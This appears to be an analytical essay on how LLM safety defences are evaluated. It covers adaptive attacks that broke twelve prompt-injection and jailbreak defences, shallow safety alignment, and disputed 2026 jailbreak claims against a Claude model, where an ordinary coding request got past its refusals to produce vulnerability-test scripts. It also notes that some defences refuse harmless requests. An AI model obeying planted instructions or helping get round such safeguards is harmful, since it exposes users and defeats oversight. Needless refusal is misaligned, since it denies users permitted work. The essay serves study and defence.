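Only two of the twelve defences faced jailbreaks in the re-test, where the attacker is the user. The other ten faced prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The user is usually the victim of these attacks, and the main targets are AI agents, language models that can act through tools. For example, an agent that reads a user's inbox might obey a planted instruction to forward the messages to a stranger.

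Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group puts a separate filter around the model. The last two defences, DataSentinel and MELON, run a check that an attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their automated attacks proposed an input, observed the response and tried again. For most of the prompt-injection defences, they also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked successful attacks by hand, because an automated attack sometimes learns to get a high score without achieving its goal.

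RPO, which adds an automatically optimised safety prompt, let through 98% of the adaptive attacks. StruQ, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, failed in every case. The table covers the other ten defences.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier or fixed test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Scrambles harmful representations | 3.8% (reported average) | 100% |
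| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% (reported) | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden check by a second model | Near zero (reported) | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden second run of the agent | 0% | 89% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
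| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |

The figures marked "reported" come from the developers' own tests. For the last seven rows, Nasr and colleagues ran both a standard attack and their adaptive search against an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded 30% of the time and the adaptive search 100%. Compared with that 30%, five of the seven defences did poorly even against the standard attack, at least on this model. Spotlighting stopped almost none of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But the standard attack succeeded only 1% of the time when Spotlighting ran on MetaSecAlign, which is itself one of the twelve defences.

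The new result for circuit breakers is more serious than the 100% success rate Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024, because the 2025 attack used ordinary text, while theirs fed the model vectors that no user could type. However, the 2025 attack also used the model's output probabilities, which a chat service usually hides.

There was already some reason to expect this result. In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. With no defence, one agent obeyed planted instructions in 56% of 100 test cases and the other in 9%. The best-scoring defence cut the first agent's rate to 12%. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than half the time against every combination of agent and defence. A filter that had caught 61% of the original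 attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on the first agent and 10% on the second.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the models and didn't measure how much the defences interfered with normal work. Their main comparison also has no adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so it can't show whether a broken defence was still better than none. Both studies broke a Protect AI filter and prompt sandwiching, so their totals of eight and twelve add up to fewer than twenty distinct defences.

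### Why the earlier tests misled

GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted the standard attack in every scenario with no defence added, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them. A fixed test can therefore reveal very little. Someone could have added a useless defence to the model, run the standard attack, and truthfully announced a 0% attack success rate.

A further problem is that developers who train a defence on known attacks often test it on similar ones. In most of machine learning, a system that has partly memorised its examples is still somewhat useful on new ones, but here an attacker chooses the new examples by looking for whatever the training missed. Nasr and colleagues observe that the defences whose developers report almost no successful attacks on public test sets often turn out to be some of the easiest to defeat.

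The two columns of the table also differ in the number of tries. The standard attack was a single template, while the search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario and succeeded if any of them worked. An attack with an independent 5% chance of success would reach 95% after about 60 tries, even without adapting. So part of the gap between the columns comes from the extra tries. Real attackers can also try repeatedly, so the higher figure is still fair. Someone planting text in a stranger's email can't usually watch the agent respond, but can often practise on the same product beforehand.

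Some developers had tried to test adaptively. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained their detector against attacks that changed to evade it, alternating between improving the attack and improving the detector. This is the min-max structure of adversarial training, the one approach that had held up for images. They reported that the detector caught both existing and adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless evaded it and made the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect from an undefended model. Such training protects against the kinds of attack it searches for, which for language leaves out many others. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that defences failed despite their developers' adaptive tests.

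Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluation is harder for language models than it was for image classifiers. Testers of image classifiers can set a precise limit on the attacker, the bound ε, and use a program that needs little compute and finds damaging changes better than any person could. Language has no such bound, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. One widely used automated attack needs about 256,000 queries to produce one short string. In the contest, the quickest participant broke a scenario with as few as 50 queries.

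People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them tried and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one beat the search with 75% and the other two did worse. A patient person may therefore still break a defence that survives every available program, and few teams can afford a contest to find out. Deciding whether an attack worked also often depends on another language model, which an attacker can fool too.

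### What a broken defence is still worth

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could withstand an attacker with a lot of computing power. They say they did not set out to measure how hard each one is to break. For the filters, their search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not see. These are sensible conditions for testing a claim of robustness, but a company deciding whether to install a filter needs to know how hard it is to break, and some of the paper's secondary results help to answer that.

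In the next table, "tries" is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Tries | Tasks | GPT-5 Mini: success | Tries | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
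| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% | 110 | 66% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

On Gemini, PIGuard made attacks fail more often and take more than three times as many tries, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish. Replacing Gemini with an undefended GPT-5 Mini would have given similar protection while keeping the agent useful. Circuit breakers and the first Constitutional Classifiers involved the same trade-off, since they refused some requests needlessly.

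Nasr and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they write that defences that only add instructions offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is true of Spotlighting on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point drop is unlikely to be sampling error, although the search varies a lot between runs and a second run could have come out differently. None of the seven defences they tried on GPT-5 Mini had a failure rate as high as 90%, and the highest was 81%. They expect a bigger budget to raise these figures, which is plausible given the contest, but they haven't shown it.

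The contest results also suggest that MELON makes attacks harder. In the one scenario tested, on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it acts, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The figures for other defences are harder to interpret. On a smaller Gemini model, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it can't make attacks work better. The difference must come from who took part in each challenge and how much they had practised.

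Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and deliberately left out one promising family. In these "plan-then-execute" designs, such as CaMeL, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't change which actions it takes. The attack would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Five of the paper's authors had also worked on CaMeL, so leaving it out denied them an easy success for their own method. The twelve did include other defences connected to the team, since prompt sandwiching comes from a guide by one of them and Model Armor is a Google product.

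Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve. None of the twelve proved as robust as reported. If the 22 image-classifier defences from 2018 and 2020 are included, two of 34 held up, or about 6%. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a new defence that works by prompting, training or filtering, but a poor one for a system that restricts what the agent can do.

By the time Nasr and colleagues' paper appeared in the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, a simplified version of its finding was already circulating. An article that one website reposted as *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested* opens with the claim that security teams are buying defences that don't work. The headline is accurate because it covers only the defences "they tested", but a reader who remembers it as "every defence is broken" will miss that Nasr and colleagues left out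 one family of defences. The study mostly tested research methods, yet the article's opening presents the result as a finding about products on sale. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", since they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

### What a prize can and cannot tell a reader

At least four of the twelve defences had passed peer review at well-known conferences: circuit breakers, MELON, PIGuard and DataSentinel. The MELON paper's title calls the method a "provable defense".

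DataSentinel appeared at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the most prestigious venues in computer security. It may have won a Distinguished Paper Award there, but this is unconfirmed. The notice on its preprint mentions only the acceptance, but it dates from April, and universities were announcing the awards in May.

Those announcements include little about the research. UC Riverside's *CSE Professor Emiliano De Cristofaro and his student received Distinguished Paper Award* (2025) gives only the winners' names, the prize and the paper's title, in two sentences. HKUST's *Dr. Shuai Wang and Team Awarded Distinguished Paper Award* calls the work "groundbreaking" and lists the team. Both winning papers describe attacks, one on supposedly anonymous synthetic data and one on hardware that protects neural networks. The paper on image defences that won at ICML in 2018 also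 described an attack. A committee takes less risk in choosing an attack paper, because one working example proves the attack, whereas it can't confirm that a defence works just by reading the paper.

Award committees don't claim to have tested the defences they judge. In the announcement of its 2025 awards, ICLR (2025) says its committee started with 36 papers that had exceptional review scores or a recommendation from a senior reviewer. Committee members picked finalists, read them all, and ranked them on "factors such as theoretical insights, practical impacts, exceptional writing, and experimental rigor". A careful committee might well reject a defence with a weak evaluation on grounds of rigour, but the process doesn't require members to attack the defence themselves.

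One of ICLR's three winners was about alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) offers both a diagnosis and a remedy, and the prize went to the paper as a whole, without separating the two. The diagnosis is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and what follows is then harmless. If something gets the model past that beginning, safety training has changed very little about how it continues.

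One of their experiments, as the blogger finisky, in *ICLR 2025 Outstanding Paper*, summarises it, measured this directly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At each position in the answer it is

D = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all possible next tokens t,

where p can stand for the probabilities after safety training and q for those before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training raises the chance of a refusing first token from 10% to 98%. Treating every other token as a single alternative, D is about 2.16. If at the twentieth token the chance of the safer of two continuations has gone only from 50% to 55%, D is about 0.005. Shallow alignment is a pattern of large values at the start and tiny ones afterwards.

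Other researchers can repeat this measurement on any model if they have both versions, so this half of the paper is fairly easy to check. Fabien Roger made a compatible observation in 2024, when he noticed that the model with circuit breakers usually refused at the start and seldom broke off later. But that was one person's observation of one model, and the diagnosis may not hold for models that companies have since trained differently.

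The remedy needs a different kind of test. Qi and colleagues trained models to return to safe answers even after the first few tokens were unsafe, and designed a fine-tuning method that limits how much those tokens can change. They claim only that the deeper training helps against "some common exploits". Prateek Mittal, a co-author, was similarly careful in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, calling deep alignment necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

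Nasr and colleagues did not include this remedy among their twelve defences, so the nearest evidence is their result for circuit breakers, which also aim to stop a harmful answer after it has begun, and which failed every time. That result supports Mittal's "not sufficient", but it doesn't show that the remedy would fail as badly, because the two methods train different things. Researchers soon began comparing the remedy with alternatives. *Towards Robust Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tan, 2025), a set of slides from a Chinese laboratory, presents the paper alongside a newer training method called DOOR. The slides are dated 11 April, eleven days before ICLR announced the prize, and already list 52 citations for the paper, so researchers had noticed it before it won.

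A reader who hears only that a paper on making alignment deeper won a prize may conclude that someone has found out how to do it. The award is better evidence that experts found the paper's diagnosis illuminating. Even on the generous assumption that a sound defence is three times as likely to win a prize as an unsound one, a prize would raise the estimated probability that a defence is sound from the starting 6% to only about 16%.

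Rankings can be more informative, provided that readers treat them only as comparisons between the models tested. In *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, Miller reports for Washington University in St. Louis that PIGuard ranked first among the models Mozilla AI tested in a large experiment on open-source safeguards. Mozilla AI's chief executive praised it specifically for detecting planted instructions in the email and table portions of one dataset. Nasr and colleagues' results agree with that ranking, since PIGuard was the hardest of the four filters to beat on Gemini, though it still failed 71% of the time. PIGuard's developers designed it to raise fewer false alarms than other filters, and they called this improvement "for free" in their paper's title. With PIGuard on Gemini, however, the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, the same share as with Protect AI's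 filter.

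## June 2026: jailbreak claims against Claude Fable 5

So many defences have been broken that a reader who hears of another failure will probably believe it. The reader will usually be right, but claims of failure can also go further than the evidence supports. In June 2026, two such claims circulated about Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. One was a post on X. The other was a report by Amazon researchers that very few outsiders had read, and it seems to have led the US government to restrict the model within about a day.

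| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| Within days | Pliny the Liberator claims on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic disputes it |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about his researchers' findings |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
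| 14 June | Security experts publish an open letter against the controls |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the version Anthropic considered safe to release to everyone. Its classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They are successors to the classifiers Anthropic invited the public to attack in 2025. Anthropic later called these safeguards the strongest it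 had applied to any model.

Anthropic published fairly good evidence at launch, along with its limits. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester reported that, in a static evaluation, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests, even when they were combined with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

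A thousand hours is a fairly short search. People needed about 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak in the 2025 demo, and at that rate there is a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

The launch post also said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would make those capabilities available to anybody only if it unlocked them, but someone who believed the post and then heard about a jailbreak could easily conclude that anybody could now use them.

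### The post on X

Pliny, who had also taken part in the 2025 challenge, announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and he posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt (its standing instructions).

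Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had used conversation to get the model past its own refusals, which does not turn off the separate classifiers. Anthropic didn't say where the outputs that weren't from Fable 5 came from, but the classifiers may have worked as intended and routed those requests to Opus 4.8.

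Screenshots can't establish which side is right, and both sides had a reputation at stake. But part of Pliny's claim could be true without contradicting the launch post, because Anthropic did not list psychological manipulation among the subjects its classifiers cover. The system prompt matters even less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

The claim soon circulated without these qualifications. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security author Bruce Schneier (2026) described Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of Mythos Preview, with guardrails against creating cyberattacks. He wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days" and didn't mention that Anthropic disputed this. A 23 June comment on the post credits Pliny.

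### Why posts and company papers disagree

Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards, describes the general problem in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He says that Twitter makes models look very easy to break, while some company papers make it look really hard. Accurate reports can create both impressions.

Much of the difference comes from what people ask for. A company's paper usually covers the few subjects it has worked hardest to protect, while someone posting on X can choose any subject. Because protection varies by subject, Davies's team took about 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological misuse as for other kinds of harm. Protection also varies by provider, and his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours for others. A single bad answer is enough for a post, whereas Davies is concerned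 with jailbreaks that work reliably through the many steps of a harmful project.

The company and its users also count jailbreaks differently. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, and people make 50,000 attempts on launch day. The company can truthfully report that one attempt in a thousand succeeds, while users can truthfully post screenshots of all 50 successes. A reader who sees those screenshots can't tell from them how many attempts failed.

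The mere existence of a jailbreak post is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards are weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with weak safeguards has a 99% chance of attracting such a post in its first week, and a model with strong safeguards has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a reader who thought the two equally likely should raise her probability that the safeguards are weak from 50% to about 52%. Knowing what the jailbreak obtained and how much work it took would change her estimate more.

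### The Amazon report and the export controls

The Amazon report was separate work. Amazon's researchers had been testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic what they found. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy then raised the findings on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Bessent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so raising the alarm could have hurt its own investment.

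The next day at 1 p.m., Anthropic got a call giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

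All the detailed accounts point to the Amazon report as the trigger, and none shows the government acting on Pliny's post. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also says that the directive came after officials learned of the Amazon report. Amazon's and Pliny's claims concerned different kinds of output, and Anthropic disputed them on different grounds. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* blurs the two by saying that reports from Amazon "and another cybersecurity researcher" had reportedly alarmed the administration, which readers could take to mean two independent findings of the same weakness.

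The government has never published its reasoning. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026) reports that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions, though it cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, and declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked who had done the evaluation, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers there have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

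Officials, mostly speaking anonymously, gave reporters more reasons for the controls. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, so those models were not national security threats. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. White House officials also said the controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

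The jailbreak can be at most part of the reason the government banned Fable 5, because the controls also covered Mythos 5. Only vetted partners could use that model, and Anthropic had already lifted its cyber safeguards for them, so they had nothing to jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan describe an older dispute that explains the controls better. Anthropic had widened access to Mythos Preview, and officials suspected one of the new users, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. SK Telecom, which some news reports identified as the company, said the suspicion had no basis. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

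### What the report showed

The best public description of the report is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with an ordinary coding request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

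She argued that this was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need this kind of help. She added that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defence.

Anthropic repeated the work on other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

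This is the most important finding in the dispute, and it comes from the company that wanted its product back on sale and was preparing to list its shares. Outsiders could check it in an afternoon if they had the report and the code, but the published accounts include neither.

Even if the comparison is entirely right, it doesn't show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which was presumably what worried officials. The researchers tested the request on flaws that weaker models can also find. Giving Fable 5 the same request with harder code could answer the question, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic reports such a test.

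Moussouris's verdict also needs some adjustment. Anthropic now describes the method as a way of bypassing its safeguards, although a minor one. Her account doesn't mention the exploit demonstration, though she may have counted it among the test scripts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the suspension, doesn't mention it either. Anthropic did produce a fix of sorts, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of what an attacker would find by adapting to the new classifier. The fix also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, as she had predicted.

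### How the rebuttal spread

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which more than 100 security professionals signed. The signatories accept that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but write that these models are "not uniquely good" and that other models can reproduce what the Amazon researchers did.

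The letter is strong evidence that these models are useful to defenders, because many of the signatories use such models every day. It is almost no evidence about the contents of the report, because the signatories had not read it. Counting a hundred signatures as a hundred assessments of the report is the same mistake as counting reposts that way. Moussouris writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and that her colleagues signed because they were convinced that "whatever the paper says" it did not justify the controls.

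The same thing happened in coverage. CyberScoop wrote that outside research "has not found ways to bypass its safeguards around hacking", a stronger statement than Anthropic made two weeks later. Willison (2026) first quoted Moussouris from a magazine, then added a link to her post, which is good practice. But he described her as "confirming" the report's contents. Although her account matches the short description Anthropic published on 12 June and may well be accurate, it was one expert's reading of an unpublished document that the company under criticism had chosen to show her.

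Willison also wrote that decision-makers without technical knowledge had been hearing for months that models able to craft cyberattacks are uniquely dangerous. Anthropic's own announcements had done much to spread that belief. When Anthropic argued that this jailbreak was minor, it sounded to officials as if the company was playing down a danger it had warned about. The signatories of the open letter don't fully agree with Anthropic here either, since Anthropic holds that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

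### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence depends on distinguishing three kinds of jailbreak. Its classifiers block requests it considers dangerous, along with a band of probably harmless requests that it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, although Anthropic also counts jailbreaks for some ambiguous requests as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

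Anthropic places every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 up to 30 June in the minor group. It had also given Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, so Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests. This gives people more chances to get round a refusal and announce a jailbreak. Other models would find the flaws in the Amazon report without any bypass, so nobody could have jailbroken them in this way.

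The weakness of the distinction is that Anthropic decides where the margin ends. In its later list of what its classifiers should block, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk. Code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw seems closer to developing exploits. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a demonstration any small model can write isn't dangerous, but then the label depends on what other models can do and not on the type of request.

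### The proposed severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale that makes this comparison explicit. It had worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four measures:

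- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets the level. Graders may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

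Suppose a researcher posts a prompt on X that makes a model list the security flaws in any website's code. The case is invented.

| Measure | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Free scanners already find the same flaws | 0 |
| Breadth | Works on many sites and many types of flaw | Highest |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works first time, with no special skill | Highest |
| Discoverability | Already public | Highest |

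This jailbreak would look alarming in a thread, but it rates CJS-0. If the prompt instead produced expert-level attacks that no other tool could match, capability gain would also get the highest score of 4, and the rating would be CJS-4. The thread might look much the same in both cases. Readers can see that the prompt is easy to use and works widely, but the rating depends on a comparison with other tools that few people posting screenshots would think to run.

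Ratings can change because each jailbreak is compared with the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that does so now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This method is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but if several companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, each can cite the others' models to score its own jailbreaks low.

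Security professionals have had some practice with scales like this. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which Anthropic cites as a precedent, has rated software flaws for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four measures a solid foundation but points out that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. The article's author would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a security non-profit with a broader AI scoring system in development. (He is a founding member of that project, as he says.)

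Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, also support the scale but object that companies grade jailbreaks of their own models and have reason to understate them. They say so many findings first appear on X partly because Anthropic and OpenAI require participants in their bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements, and many jailbreakers would rather publish. Anthropic's new reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement, but it doesn't pay.

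Writing in August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work. None appears to have adopted the scale since, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a second version.

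## Norms for public claims about safety results

Anthropic's draft severity scale would standardise how companies describe jailbreaks, but no safety organisation seems to have published an equivalent for announcing defences. The existing norms come mostly from academic conferences, health news and individual researchers, and were often meant to solve a different problem.

### Limits on promotion during review

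Since 2015, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, has forbidden authors to discuss submitted papers with the media before acceptance, according to the *List of Approved TC Motions* from PAMI-TC, the committee at whose meetings attendees vote on the conference's rules. By 2021, social media campaigns had largely replaced press releases, and it was unclear whether the rule covered them. PAMI-TC's *Motion* proposed to ban social media promotion during review. Its drafters worried that reviewers would think, "if so many people on social media are excited, mustn't it be good?" They also considered the campaigns unfair to groups with few followers, and wanted peer review to catch false claims before the public heard them.

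The reviewer they had in mind makes the same mistake as a reader who counts reposts as independent tests. But the ban exempted arXiv and its automatic posts, on the grounds that mainly experts follow them, so a paper could still circulate from its first day.

Attendees approved the ban by 370 votes to 83, according to CVF's *CVPR 2021 Voting Results* (2021). For the 2022 conference, CVPR's *Reviewer Guidelines* set a silence period of about four and a half months, starting four weeks before the submission deadline.

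In 2023, 22 researchers proposed repealing the ban. They argued in their motion, recorded in PAMI-TC's meeting notes, that nobody could enforce it fairly. They wrote that it restricted authors but not their colleagues or influential people outside the field, so well-known authors still got publicity and the rest got none. The repeal passed by 626 votes to 418 (CVF, *CVPR 2023 Voting Results*, 2023), so 40% of voters still wanted the ban.

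Authors may now post about a submitted paper as long as they don't name the conference before it announces its decisions. CVPR's 2026 author guidelines also keep the older media embargo, under which authors may describe the technology and its significance but not discuss the submitted paper with the media. Authors who break the embargo lose their place in the proceedings. The rule against naming the conference protects anonymous review to some extent, but it doesn't require claims to be accurate. An author could tell a million followers that a new method is 40 times better, whether or not that is true, as long as the post doesn't say that CVPR is reviewing the paper.

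The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, went further. From 2018, it rejected submissions if the authors posted a preprint under their own names between one month before the deadline and the decision. ACL dropped this rule in early 2024 but still cautions authors not to overpublicise their work, because it needs to find qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote it. It now puts more of the burden on reviewers, who must disclose what they already know about a paper. ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing system, gives priority to reviews from people who don't know who the authors are.

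In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) found that the share of papers with a preprint online during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. In 2019, the 50 institutions that publish most posted early about as often as the least prolific ones. By 2025, the rates were 52% for the top 50 and 36% for the least prolific.

Pranav and colleagues also analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers. For papers from the top 50 institutions, reviewers who knew the authors gave an average score of 3.47 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 3.21. There was no significant difference for papers from other institutions. Pranav and colleagues treat the gap as favouritism, since all the papers were good enough to accept. But accepted papers vary a great deal in quality, and the researchers whom reviewers recognise may write better ones. The reviews start only in late 2023, so they give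 little basis for comparing scores under the old and new rules. The conclusion that the old rule failed to protect under-represented researchers rests largely on a survey of 75 people and 14 interviews.

In that survey, 22% of respondents in a group of research areas that includes safety and alignment promoted their work before submitting it, compared with 7% in a group that includes translation and low-resource languages. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the view that safety and alignment researchers announce their work early.

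### The case for open promotion

For a safety result, the best argument against silence is that attackers need to know a defence exists. The circuit breakers announcement drew a public critique, a probing comparison and a serious outside attack within about six weeks, while the conference presentation came six months later. Reviewers would not have attacked the method in the meantime. An embargo would have delayed the hype and probably also the tests. (It would also have no hold over a company that announces results in a blog post and never submits them to a conference.)

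Weissburg and colleagues defend promotion on different grounds, arguing that conferences accept thousands of papers, so somebody has to choose which ones deserve attention. They compare the influencers who do this to journalists and ask them to uphold journalistic standards, by which they mainly mean showing a range of topics, authors and institutions. They found that the two accounts they studied shared mostly work from US institutions, although their affiliation data probably overstate the US share. About 80% of the first authors whose gender they could estimate were men, close to the 77% among new computing PhDs in a US survey.

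Those standards don't include checking whether a claim is true, which is the part of a journalist's job that matters most for a safety result. AK shared about five papers a day during the study period and could hardly have tested them. But one short sentence would tell followers whether anyone outside the team has attacked a new defence.

*Everything changes, and stays the same, because humans are human*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, urges scientists to promote their work themselves. It says Newton lost a publicity battle with Leibniz because Leibniz understood communication better, and it tells readers, "Be the influencer." It also offers a safeguard, arguing that followers have to trust a scientist and want to learn something, so honest teaching builds an audience while advertising drives it away.

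This safeguard works only if followers find out when the scientist was wrong. A defence may take months to fail, and corrections usually get less attention than the claims they correct. A good teacher can also clearly explain a method that doesn't work. Not everybody starts with an audience, either. In Pranav and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents (seven of twelve) from the countries that publish least did no promotion at all, compared with 10% in the countries that publish most. Some interviewees thought self-promotion brought little benefit to someone with a small network.

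### Understating what systems can do

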